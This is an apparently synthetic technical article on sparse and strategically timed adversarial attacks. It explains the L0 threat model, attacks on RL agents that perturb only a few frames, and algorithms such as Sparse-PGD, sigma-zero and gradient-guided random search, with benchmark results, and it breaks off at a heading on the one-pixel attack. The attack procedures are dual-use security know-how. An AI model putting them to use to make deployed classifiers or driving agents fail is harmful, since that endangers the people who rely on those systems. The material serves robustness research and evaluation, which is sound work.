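# Sparse and strategically timed adversarial attacks

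## How do few-feature and few-moment attacks differ from ordinary adversarial attacks?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, meant to make the model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker shifts every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and a network that had recognised the picture now mislabels it. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Security researchers class this as an evasion attack because it manipulates the inputs to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data.

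Adversarial attacks limit how much the attacker can change the input, since otherwise the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The usual limit caps how much each feature can change, where a feature is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Sparse attacks let the attacker change only a handful of features, but by as much as the input range allows. Strategically timed attacks target an agent, a program that acts step by step in a game, a simulator or a vehicle, and disturb what it observes at only a few steps.

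### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually pass the raw scores, called logits, through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

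Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $J(x, y; \theta)$, a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label $y$. An attacker instead holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the input $x$ to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, which takes only one backward pass through the network to compute. The gradient is a list of $d$ slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. These slopes are accurate only close to $x$, and this limitation matters much more for sparse attacks than for ordinary ones.

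A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build a substitute model and attack that. Attacking a substitute often works because adversarial inputs tend to transfer between models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) perturbed handwritten digits to fool one model and fed them to others, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of models. Biggio and Roli point out in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field, that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an image classifier, for example, knows that its features are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on.

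### Measuring the size of a change

Four measures recur throughout the literature. Take a perturbation of four features, (0.5, −0.1, 0, 0).

- The ℓ0 count is the number of changed features, here 2. Most papers call it the ℓ0 norm, though strictly it is not a norm.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.6.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, here about 0.51.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.5.

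The budget is the largest change an attacker may make, in whichever measure applies. An ℓ0 budget must also specify whether it counts pixels or channel values, because a colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels differs, and most later work on images does the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 channel values. A budget of 20 pixels lets the attacker change up to 60 of those values, three times as many as a budget of 20 channel values allows.

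The meaning of "sparse" has also changed. Older security papers, and Biggio and Roli too, use it for attacks with an ℓ1 budget, because such a budget tends to concentrate the change in a few features. But it also allows the change to be spread across many. An ℓ1 budget of 2, for example, allows two features to move by 1 each or a thousand features to move by 0.002 each. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) notes that the ℓ1 ball (the set of changes within an ℓ1 budget) is the closest convex relative of the ℓ0 ball. Convex sets are far easier to search. The same paper attributes difficulties in training against ℓ1 attacks to perturbations that stay within the ℓ1 budget without being sparse.

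### The ordinary attack and the sparse attack

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the ordinary attack in its standard form. With features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it reads

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \quad \text{where} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every feature } i .$$

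Every feature may move, none may move by more than $\epsilon$ (in the notation of norms, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$), and the result must still be a valid input. This is a dense attack. The sparse attack keeps the objective and the valid range and replaces the cap on each change with a cap on their number:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every feature } i .$$

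For colour images, sparsity is measured by the number of pixels changed. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) treats sparse and ordinary attacks as the same maximisation over two different sets of permitted images, so the formal difference between them is small.

A dense perturbation stays near the original image, where the gradient is still a decent guide. A sparse perturbation may turn a black pixel white, and the gradient at the pixel's original value may poorly predict the effect of such a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes the k-pixel attack as a joint choice of which pixels to change and which values to give them, and stresses that even a single permitted pixel change is not small.

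Some attackers look for the smallest change that succeeds instead of fixing a budget in advance. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and Croce and Hein minimised the number of pixels changed. When the budget is fixed, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack causes errors on 30 of those 90, robust accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is one third. A better attack might have caused more errors, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robustness. Establishing a lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget changes the model's answer on a given input.

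### Two models that a dense attack cannot tell apart

A linear model shows why the two budgets lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model takes 1,000 features, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

A dense attack lowers the score by moving every feature by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why imperceptible changes work. With $n$ features and an average absolute weight of $m$, the effect is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features while the largest single change stays at $\epsilon$.

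A sparse attacker instead changes the $k$ features that can contribute most, where each feature's largest possible contribution is its weight times how far it can still move. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this rule to find the worst case of a linear score under a pixel budget.

One model, A, has ten weights of 1 and 990 weights of 0.01. Another, B, has 1,000 weights of 0.0199. The absolute weights sum to 19.9 in both, so changing every feature by 0.03 moves either score by 0.03 × 19.9 = 0.597. Changing two features by 1 each can move A's score by as much as 2, but moves B's by only about 0.04.

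Suppose each model receives an input with a score of 1, and every feature can move by 1 in the harmful direction. A dense attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.03 cannot flip either model's answer, since both require an $\epsilon$ just over 0.05. Changing two features is enough to flip A's answer, whereas flipping B's takes 51. Robustness to dense attacks therefore does not guarantee robustness to sparse ones. The converse is also false. If B's score is only 0.5, the model withstands any change to 25 features, but a dense attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.03 flips its answer.

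To compare attacks across norms, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, set each budget to the size, in its own norm, of a perturbation that changes every feature by $\epsilon$. With 1,000 features and $\epsilon$ = 0.03, the ℓ2 budget is 0.949 and the ℓ1 budget is 30. The greatest possible effects on the two models under these budgets are shown below, with the two-feature attack added for comparison.

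| What the attacker may do | Change in score, model A | Change in score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Move every feature by up to 0.03 (ℓ∞) | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Add a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.949 (ℓ2) | 3.01 | 0.597 |
| Spend a total change of 30, at most 1 per feature (ℓ1) | 10.2 | 0.597 |
| Move two features by up to 1 each (ℓ0) | 2 | 0.04 |

A fares worse the more the budget allows an attacker to concentrate the change on a few features. B's weights are all equal, so concentrating the change gives the attacker no advantage. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) measures the evenness of the weights as the sum of their absolute values divided by the product of the number of features and the largest absolute weight. This measure is 1 for B and 0.0199 for A.

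The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that when a linear classifier faces dense attacks, adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) penalises the sum of its absolute weights. That sum is the same for A and B, so the penalty does not favour B. Demontis and colleagues showed that a defence against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget should instead penalise the largest absolute weight, which is about fifty times as large in A as in B.

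The example shows that a good score against dense attacks is not, by itself, evidence of robustness to sparse ones. We cannot tell from it how often real networks resemble A, because both models are invented and deep networks are not linear.

### Agents and the choice of moments

An agent works through an episode of $L$ steps. At step $t$ it receives an observation $s_t$ (in a video game, the last few frames on the screen), chooses an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return is the total reward over the episode, and training aims to maximize it. Many training methods also estimate action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Some agents simply take the action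 with the highest Q-value. Others compute a probability for each action and sample one according to those probabilities.

A policy of this kind closely resembles a classifier whose classes are actions, so attacks on image classifiers can be applied to it almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues treated the policy's highest-ranked action as the correct label and perturbed the observation to raise the loss on that label. They did this at every step, so their attack is uniform.

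Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that the likeness to a classifier goes only so far. What counts in an episode is the reward that the agent loses, and a wrong action often costs nothing. In the game Pong, it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is at the other end of the screen. An attacker who perturbs every frame also runs a greater risk of detection. They therefore stated a new problem, in which the attacker chooses the perturbations $\delta_t$ and also a switch $b_t$ for each step:

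$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{t} b_t \le \Gamma .$$

Here $R$ is the expected return when the agent sees the altered observations $\bar{s}_t$. The variable $b_t$ is 1 when the attacker attacks and 0 when the agent sees the true observation. The number of attacks may not exceed $\Gamma$, which is much smaller than $L$.

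The formula does not yet bound the size of a single strike. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) attack simulated driving agents and add the bound $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. They also let the attacker maximise its own reward, so it can pursue aims such as causing a collision. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, each strike is an ordinary dense attack, and only its timing is sparse. An attacker could also limit both the number of pixels and the number of frames, say to five pixels in ten frames.

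### What the two restrictions have in common

The sparse attack can be written the same way. The altered input is $x_i + b_i v_i$, where the switch $b_i$ is 1 if the attacker changes feature $i$, and at most $k$ switches can be 1. Once the switches are set, the attacker faces an ordinary adversarial problem of finding good values for the chosen features, or good perturbations for the chosen frames. Both restrictions require the attacker to choose a subset first, either $k$ of $d$ features or $\Gamma$ of $L$ steps.

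There are too many subsets to try them all. Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to pick five pixels from a 28 by 28 image, without counting the choice of pixel values. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to place ten strikes in an episode of 200 steps. Small adjustments help in a dense attack, but they don't help much in choosing a subset, because each pixel is either in it or out of it.

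For a linear score, choosing which features to change is easy, since the attacker just takes those with the largest contributions. It becomes hard when the effect of changing one feature depends on which others have changed. In a network, that happens because the layers mix the features. In an episode, it happens because a strike at step 10 may send the agent somewhere else, which changes the observation at step 11 and the damage a strike could do there. Someone attacking a running agent also can't undo a strike and try another, as they could with a set of pixels in an image, and has to decide about the present frame without knowing whether a better moment is coming. Lin and colleagues judged their own optimisation problem too difficult to solve directly and used a rule of thumb instead.

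### Origins

Attacks that make a few well-chosen changes are older than attacks that make barely visible ones. Biggio and Roli date the study of adversarial inputs to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter. Work on evading malware detectors followed. Image attacks came in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues used gradients to fool neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, including one for handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues found much the same thing while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They found a barely visible adversarial perturbation for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and this result drew wide attention. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its slope. It made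 dense attacks fast enough to run by the thousand.

In early 2017, Huang and colleagues extended adversarial attacks to agents trained by three methods, perturbing every frame the agents saw in four Atari games. In many cases, perturbations with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more, though they were too small to survive storing the image at the usual 8 bits. Attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which change a few pixels by a lot, did the most damage at equal $\epsilon$. In one Pong frame, the best such perturbation in effect painted a false ball below the real one. Within weeks, Lin and colleagues introduced an attack that perturbed only the frames in which the agent most strongly preferred one action to another.

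In May 2017, Kos and Song proposed a similar idea in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. They perturbed a frame only when the agent's own estimate of future reward passed a threshold, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode of Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame regardless of this estimate, about 125 in all, did far less harm.

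## How does an attacker with the model's gradients find the few features to change?

A dense attack can use the gradients of the loss almost directly, by moving each feature a short way in the direction its gradient indicates. A sparse attack must use the same gradients to choose which $k$ features to change and what new value to give each. Sparse attacks differ mainly in how much they rely on the gradients to make these choices.

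### Why ordinary optimisation struggles

Gradient methods work best with quantities that are convex and differentiable, and the ℓ0 count of changed features is neither. Suppose there are two features and a budget of one change. The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both respect the budget, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) changes two features and exceeds it, so an attacker can't gradually trade a change in the first feature for one in the second. The count also has no useful slope for deciding which feature to restore. It stays at 1 whether a feature changes by 0.9 or 0.001, and falls to 0 only when the change is exactly zero.

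*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda that finding a solution with the smallest ℓ0 count is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result concerns the worst case. On real networks, attacks often find very sparse perturbations within seconds, but they can't guarantee that no sparser one exists.

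The slopes can mislead even when only one pixel is at stake. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$, let $v$ be the change to that pixel's $C$ colour channels, and let $\Delta m$ be the true change in the margin. Then

$$\left|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\right| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

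where $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can vary as the pixel's colour changes. If an attacker moves three channels by 0.03 each, $\|v\|_2^2$ is 0.0027. If the attacker turns the pixel from black to white, it is 3. Going from the small change to the full one multiplies the predicted effect by 33 and the possible error by about 1,100.

In practice the error is large. The same paper stopped a search partway through, used the gradient to predict the effect of changing each further pixel, and compared the predictions with the true effects. On nine networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the most promising gradients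 should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

### Three early attacks

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, builds a perturbation greedily. It uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class score with respect to every feature, to compute a saliency map. This map rates how much each feature could help push the model towards a class the attacker chooses. JSMA then changes the features that matter most, as *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes.

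Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the other direction, from many changes to few. It starts from a successful perturbation of small Euclidean length, which may change every pixel. It then estimates how much each change contributes by multiplying it by the gradient with respect to that pixel, and restores the pixels with the smallest products to their original values.

SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) uses the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the network assigns to different classes. This surface is often nearly flat close to an ordinary image. SparseFool treats it as exactly flat there, so it can treat the network as a linear model, for which choosing the features to change is easy. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes SparseFool as a sparse extension of DeepFool,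 an earlier attack that looks for the nearest boundary and steps across it.

SparseFool doesn't strictly limit the number of changes, and it does poorly when a limit is imposed afterwards. *Sparse-PGD* cut SparseFool's perturbations down to 20 pixels and tested them on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist dense attacks. The network's accuracy fell from 87.4% on unaltered images to 52.6%. A newer attack, also limited to 20 pixels, reduced it to 9.0%.

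### Why keeping the largest changes gets stuck

The standard dense attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then projects the result onto the nearest perturbation inside the budget. Croce and Hein adapted it to sparse attacks in 2019 as PGD0. With an ℓ0 budget, and ignoring the limits of the input range, projection keeps the $k$ largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

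Suppose the attacker may change only one of three features. The current perturbation is (0.8, 0, 0), the loss rises with slopes (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), and each step adds half of the slope. The step gives (0.85, 0.25, 0.1), and the projection keeps only the largest entry, leaving (0.85, 0, 0). Feature 2 has five times the slope of feature 1, but every projection resets it to zero, so it never overtakes feature 1. If the step were more than four times as long, the projection would keep feature 2 immediately, but the choice would then depend entirely on the slopes, which are poor guides to the effect of full-sized changes.

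*SegPAR* (2026), like other papers, describes this problem by saying that PGD0 is prone to local optima. *Sparse-PGD* measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, which classified 76.2% of clean images correctly. With 20 pixels and no restarts, PGD0 reduced robust accuracy to 49.4%. The full Sparse-PGD attack, run with the first of its two gradients, reduced it to 18.1%.

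### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD separates the question of where to change the image from the question of what to change it to. It writes the perturbation as

$$\delta = p \odot m ,$$

where $p$ stores a proposed change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask that holds 1 for the $k$ chosen pixels and 0 for all others, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Because gradient steps can't adjust zeros and ones, the attack also gives every pixel a score $\tilde m$ that can take any value. From a random start, it repeats these steps:

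1. Pass the scores through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Set the mask to 1 at the $k$ highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Apply $p \odot m$ to the image and compute the loss and its gradient. Stop if the model errs.
3. Move the stored changes in $p$ by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the slope, and clip them so that the pixels stay valid.
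4. Adjust the scores along their own gradient, scaled to a fixed length.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores.

Selecting the pixels with the $k$ highest scores is a discontinuous operation, so the loss has no usable gradient with respect to the scores. In step 4, the attack ignores this selection when computing how to update the scores. It updates each pixel's score using the gradient of the loss at that pixel times the pixel's stored change. This product estimates how switching the pixel on would affect the loss.

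Scores carry over from one step to the next, so a pixel outside the mask can gain a little at each step until it overtakes one inside. This removes the trap in the three-feature example. But the mask changes only when the order of the scores changes, and it can still freeze, which is why step 5 adds restarts. The paper added the pieces to PGD0 one at a time on the network described above. Splitting the perturbation into $p$ and $m$ first weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 49.4% to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores then lowered it to 33.9%, and adding restarts lowered it to 18.1%.

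Step 3 has two versions. The projected gradient multiplies the slopes by the mask, so only the $k$ pixels in use get new values. The others keep their last colour, which may be the random one they started with, and a pixel with a bad stored colour looks useless even if it is in a good place. The unprojected gradient multiplies the slopes by the sigmoid of the scores instead. Because the sigmoid is never zero and the update uses only the sign, every pixel's stored colour keeps improving, even when the pixel is not in use. However, these updates no longer match the perturbation that the model receives.

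Neither version is stronger on every network. With 20 pixels changed, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 9.0% robust accuracy under the projected version and 15.6% under the unprojected version. For a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, the figures were 6.3% under the projected version and 5.8% under the unprojected one. The standard evaluation, Sparse-AutoAttack, therefore runs both versions along with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

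### σ-zero

Sparse-PGD works within a fixed budget. σ-zero looks for the fewest changes that will do, and it deals with the awkward count by replacing it with a smooth one:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

A feature that hasn't changed adds 0 to the sum, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. Unlike the true count, the sum has a slope, which is steepest for small changes (around 0.02). A gradient step that lowers the sum therefore shrinks changes that are already close to zero the most.

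Cinà and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

$$\max\big(\text{margin},\,0\big) + \mathbb{1}[\text{model still correct}] \;+\; \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. As long as the model is right, the first part is at least 1, and the attack follows its gradient to reduce the margin. Once the model is wrong, the first part becomes 0 and only the count remains, so the attack starts removing changes. If it removes too many, the model is right again and the first part returns. The attack therefore needs no setting to balance the two goals, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack has to search for a suitable balance on every image.

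A smooth count shrinks changes without making them exactly zero, so σ-zero also removes small changes in each iteration. The attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1 or −1, takes a step, and clips the result to the valid range. It then sets every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. The threshold rises slightly if the model is now wrong, so that the next iteration removes larger changes, and falls if the model is still right. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks over the run, and the attack keeps the sparsest successful result so far.

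#### One update by hand

Suppose an input has three features, (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), and a linear model has a margin of 0.6 at this input, with slopes −1, 0.2 and 0.8. All changes start at zero, where the smooth count is flat, so the gradient consists of those three slopes. The largest slope already has size 1, so scaling changes nothing. With the default step size of 1 and threshold of 0.3, the first update runs as follows.

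| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change after a step against the gradient | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Change after clipping to the range 0 to 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Change after zeroing everything below 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |

The new margin is 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.6, so the model makes an error. The attack stores this perturbation and its count of 2, then raises the threshold to about 0.31.

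Only the smooth count now has a gradient, and its slope is about four times as steep at −0.5 as at 0.8. After scaling, the gradient is about (0.25, 0, −1). A step of size 1 would move feature 3 from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model would be right again. Later in the run, when the step size is down to 0.3, the same update gives (0.73, 0, −0.2). With the threshold near 0.3, the cut removes the change to feature 3, and the margin is 0.6 − 0.73 = −0.13, so the smaller step lets the attack succeed by changing only one feature.

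#### What the parts contribute

On the CIFAR-10 network that needed the most changes, the attack with the smooth count alone altered a median of 3,004 of the 3,072 channel values. Adding a cut at a fixed threshold reduced this to 505, and scaling the gradient as well reduced it to 32. Letting the threshold rise and fall, as the complete attack does, left that median unchanged and lowered it only from 21 to 20 on a second network. This adjustment may mainly save the attacker from having to choose a good threshold. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, the longer preprint of the same work, tried starting thresholds from 0 to 0.5 and values of $\sigma$ from 0.0000001 to 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 network, and the median stayed between 12 and 14.

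### How few changes σ-zero needs

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks: two for MNIST (handwritten digits), ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist dense attacks. The attack ran for 1,000 iterations on each image and, when allowed to change enough features, made every network misclassify every image.

The two digit-recognition networks failed after medians of 9 and 16 changed pixels out of 784. On CIFAR-10, the medians ranged from 5 channel values, for an undefended network, to 32. In the main comparison on ImageNet, four networks failed after medians of 3, 5, 13 and 23 changed values. The network with a median of 5 was undefended, and the paper lists the other three as robust to dense attacks. An ImageNet input at the usual size has 150,528 values, so even 23 values are only about 0.015% of the image.

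These medians make the networks look somewhat weaker than they are, because an image that a network gets wrong before any attack counts as a success with zero changes. The network with a median of 3 has a listed accuracy of about 63%, so more than a third of its entries would be zeros. The last two ImageNet networks have a median of 0 for the same reason. The typical number of changes for correctly classified images must be higher than these medians.

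This problem doesn't affect the comparison with other attacks, since the zeros are the same for all of them. Among the fast attacks, the next best after σ-zero was Fast Minimum Norm, a general gradient attack that can minimise any of the usual norms. It needed to change a median of 58 values on the ImageNet network where σ-zero needed 23, and 52 on the CIFAR-10 network where σ-zero needed 32. The slower Brendel and Bethge attack came closer, with medians of 31 and 34. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It took between 178 and 232 seconds per image on the four ImageNet networks, while σ-zero took between 1.2 and 5.7.

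σ-zero's lead shrinks with only 100 iterations. σ-zero still succeeded on every image, but the Brendel and Bethge attack found smaller median perturbations on five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, according to the tables in the longer version of the paper.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks built for a fixed budget, stopping σ-zero as soon as it succeeded within that budget. With 100 changed values, it fooled the six ImageNet networks on 78.8% to 99.7% of images, compared with 66.3% to 95.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. The paper puts σ-zero ahead in 17 of 18 configurations. The exception is a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks, where unprojected Sparse-PGD succeeded on 84.6% of images with 50 values and σ-zero on 82.7%. The count of 17 doesn't reflect some near ties, since Sparse-PGD was also ahead by less than a percentage point on two other CIFAR-10 networks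 when the budget was 24 values.

### What AttackBench found

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it outperforms earlier ones, but they use different networks, settings and computing time. To compare attacks on equal terms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks against the same networks, counted every forward and backward pass, and stopped any attack that exceeded its limit. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results.

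Their score compares each attack with an imaginary one that always does as well as the best attack in the test. For each of the two, they plot robust accuracy against the size of the budget and measure the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. If $\rho$ is the accuracy without any attack and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the imaginary attack reaches zero, the score of attack $a$ is

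$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{best}}} .$$

Suppose the accuracy is 0.9 and the best attacks together bring it to zero at 50 changes, with an area of 15. An attack with an area of 21 then scores (45 − 21) / (45 − 15) = 0.8. A perfect score of 1 means only that no other attack in the test did better on any image.

*σ-zero* reports that its ℓ0 attack clearly beat every competing implementation in the benchmark on nine additional robust networks, and came very close to the hypothetical best attack. The σ-zero and benchmark papers share three authors, but this is less of a concern because the benchmark's code is public and anyone can add an attack.

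### Counting pixels changes the ranking

σ-zero counts single channel values, and Sparse-PGD counts pixels. σ-zero therefore has no reason to keep its changes together in a few pixels. A perturbation that changes 21 values in 21 different pixels is very sparse by its own measure and still fails a 20-pixel test, while one that changes all 60 values in 20 pixels passes.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested both attacks against a pixel budget. σ-zero ran without the budget and minimised the number of channel values it changed, so the test counted a success only if the result changed no more pixels than the budget allowed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column shows Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), a newer attack from the same paper.

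| Network | Pixels | PGD0 | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 29.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
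| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 26.4 |

On CIFAR-10, σ-zero performs far worse than Sparse-PGD and no better than PGD0. This doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, because σ-zero was solving a different problem. It does much better on ImageNet, where it beats both versions of Sparse-PGD on one of the robust networks, even when measured by pixel count. A claim that one sparse attack is stronger than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the budget counted.

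### Letting the loss decide

GRS, published in November 2026, starts from the observation that Sparse-PGD follows the gradient at every step without checking whether the loss gets worse. GRS uses the gradient only to generate candidate changes.

GRS begins with $k$ random pixels in random colours. At each step it proposes a swap that drops some of these pixels and adds others. The choice is random, but the gradients make promising pixels more likely to be picked. GRS sets each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of that channel's gradient, runs the model on the result, and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. After rejecting a swap, it excludes the pixels involved until another swap succeeds, so that it doesn't keep trying the same few.

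The size of the slopes predicts little, as the correlations above show, but their signs are more useful. On the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, the colour indicated by the signs was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On robust ImageNet networks, the slopes also ranked the pixels already in use fairly well by how much they contributed, with a rank correlation of about 0.64, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for new candidates. GRS therefore relies on the gradient more when dropping pixels than when adding them.

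A simplified calculation in the paper shows why checking each step matters so much. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attack, and the gradient carries no information. The attack can change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. An attack that accepts every step finds a suitable set about once in 70 million steps, while one that tries random single swaps and keeps only those that help needs about 300. Real networks don't fit these assumptions as neatly, but the experiments support the same conclusion. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy was 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points higher, and no other change to the method weakened the attack nearly as much.

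GRS beat Sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main settings, and was significantly stronger in eight. It clearly lost in the remaining setting, shown in the second row of the table, where the ensemble's three attacks together reached 4.7%. On CIFAR-10, GRS took between a fifth and a quarter of the time Sparse-AutoAttack did. Before GRS, even the strongest standard test could overestimate a network's robustness to 20 changed pixels by a few percentage points.

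All of these attacks need gradients from the target or a substitute model. *Sparse-PGD* computed 20-pixel perturbations on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another with a different architecture. They fooled the second network in 40% to 57% of cases, depending on the direction of transfer and the version of the attack, compared with 28% to 37% for perturbations from Sparse-RS. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* nevertheless regards poor transfer as the main weakness of gradient-based sparse attacks. It favours training a separate network to generate perturbations, because these transfer better to models the attacker has never seen.

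## How does an attacker without the gradients find them?

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients may still be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Some systems return a score for every class, so the attacker can compute the margin after each change and see whether it helped. Others return only the winning label. An attacker who can't query the target at all has to build the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers to the target.

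### The one-pixel attack

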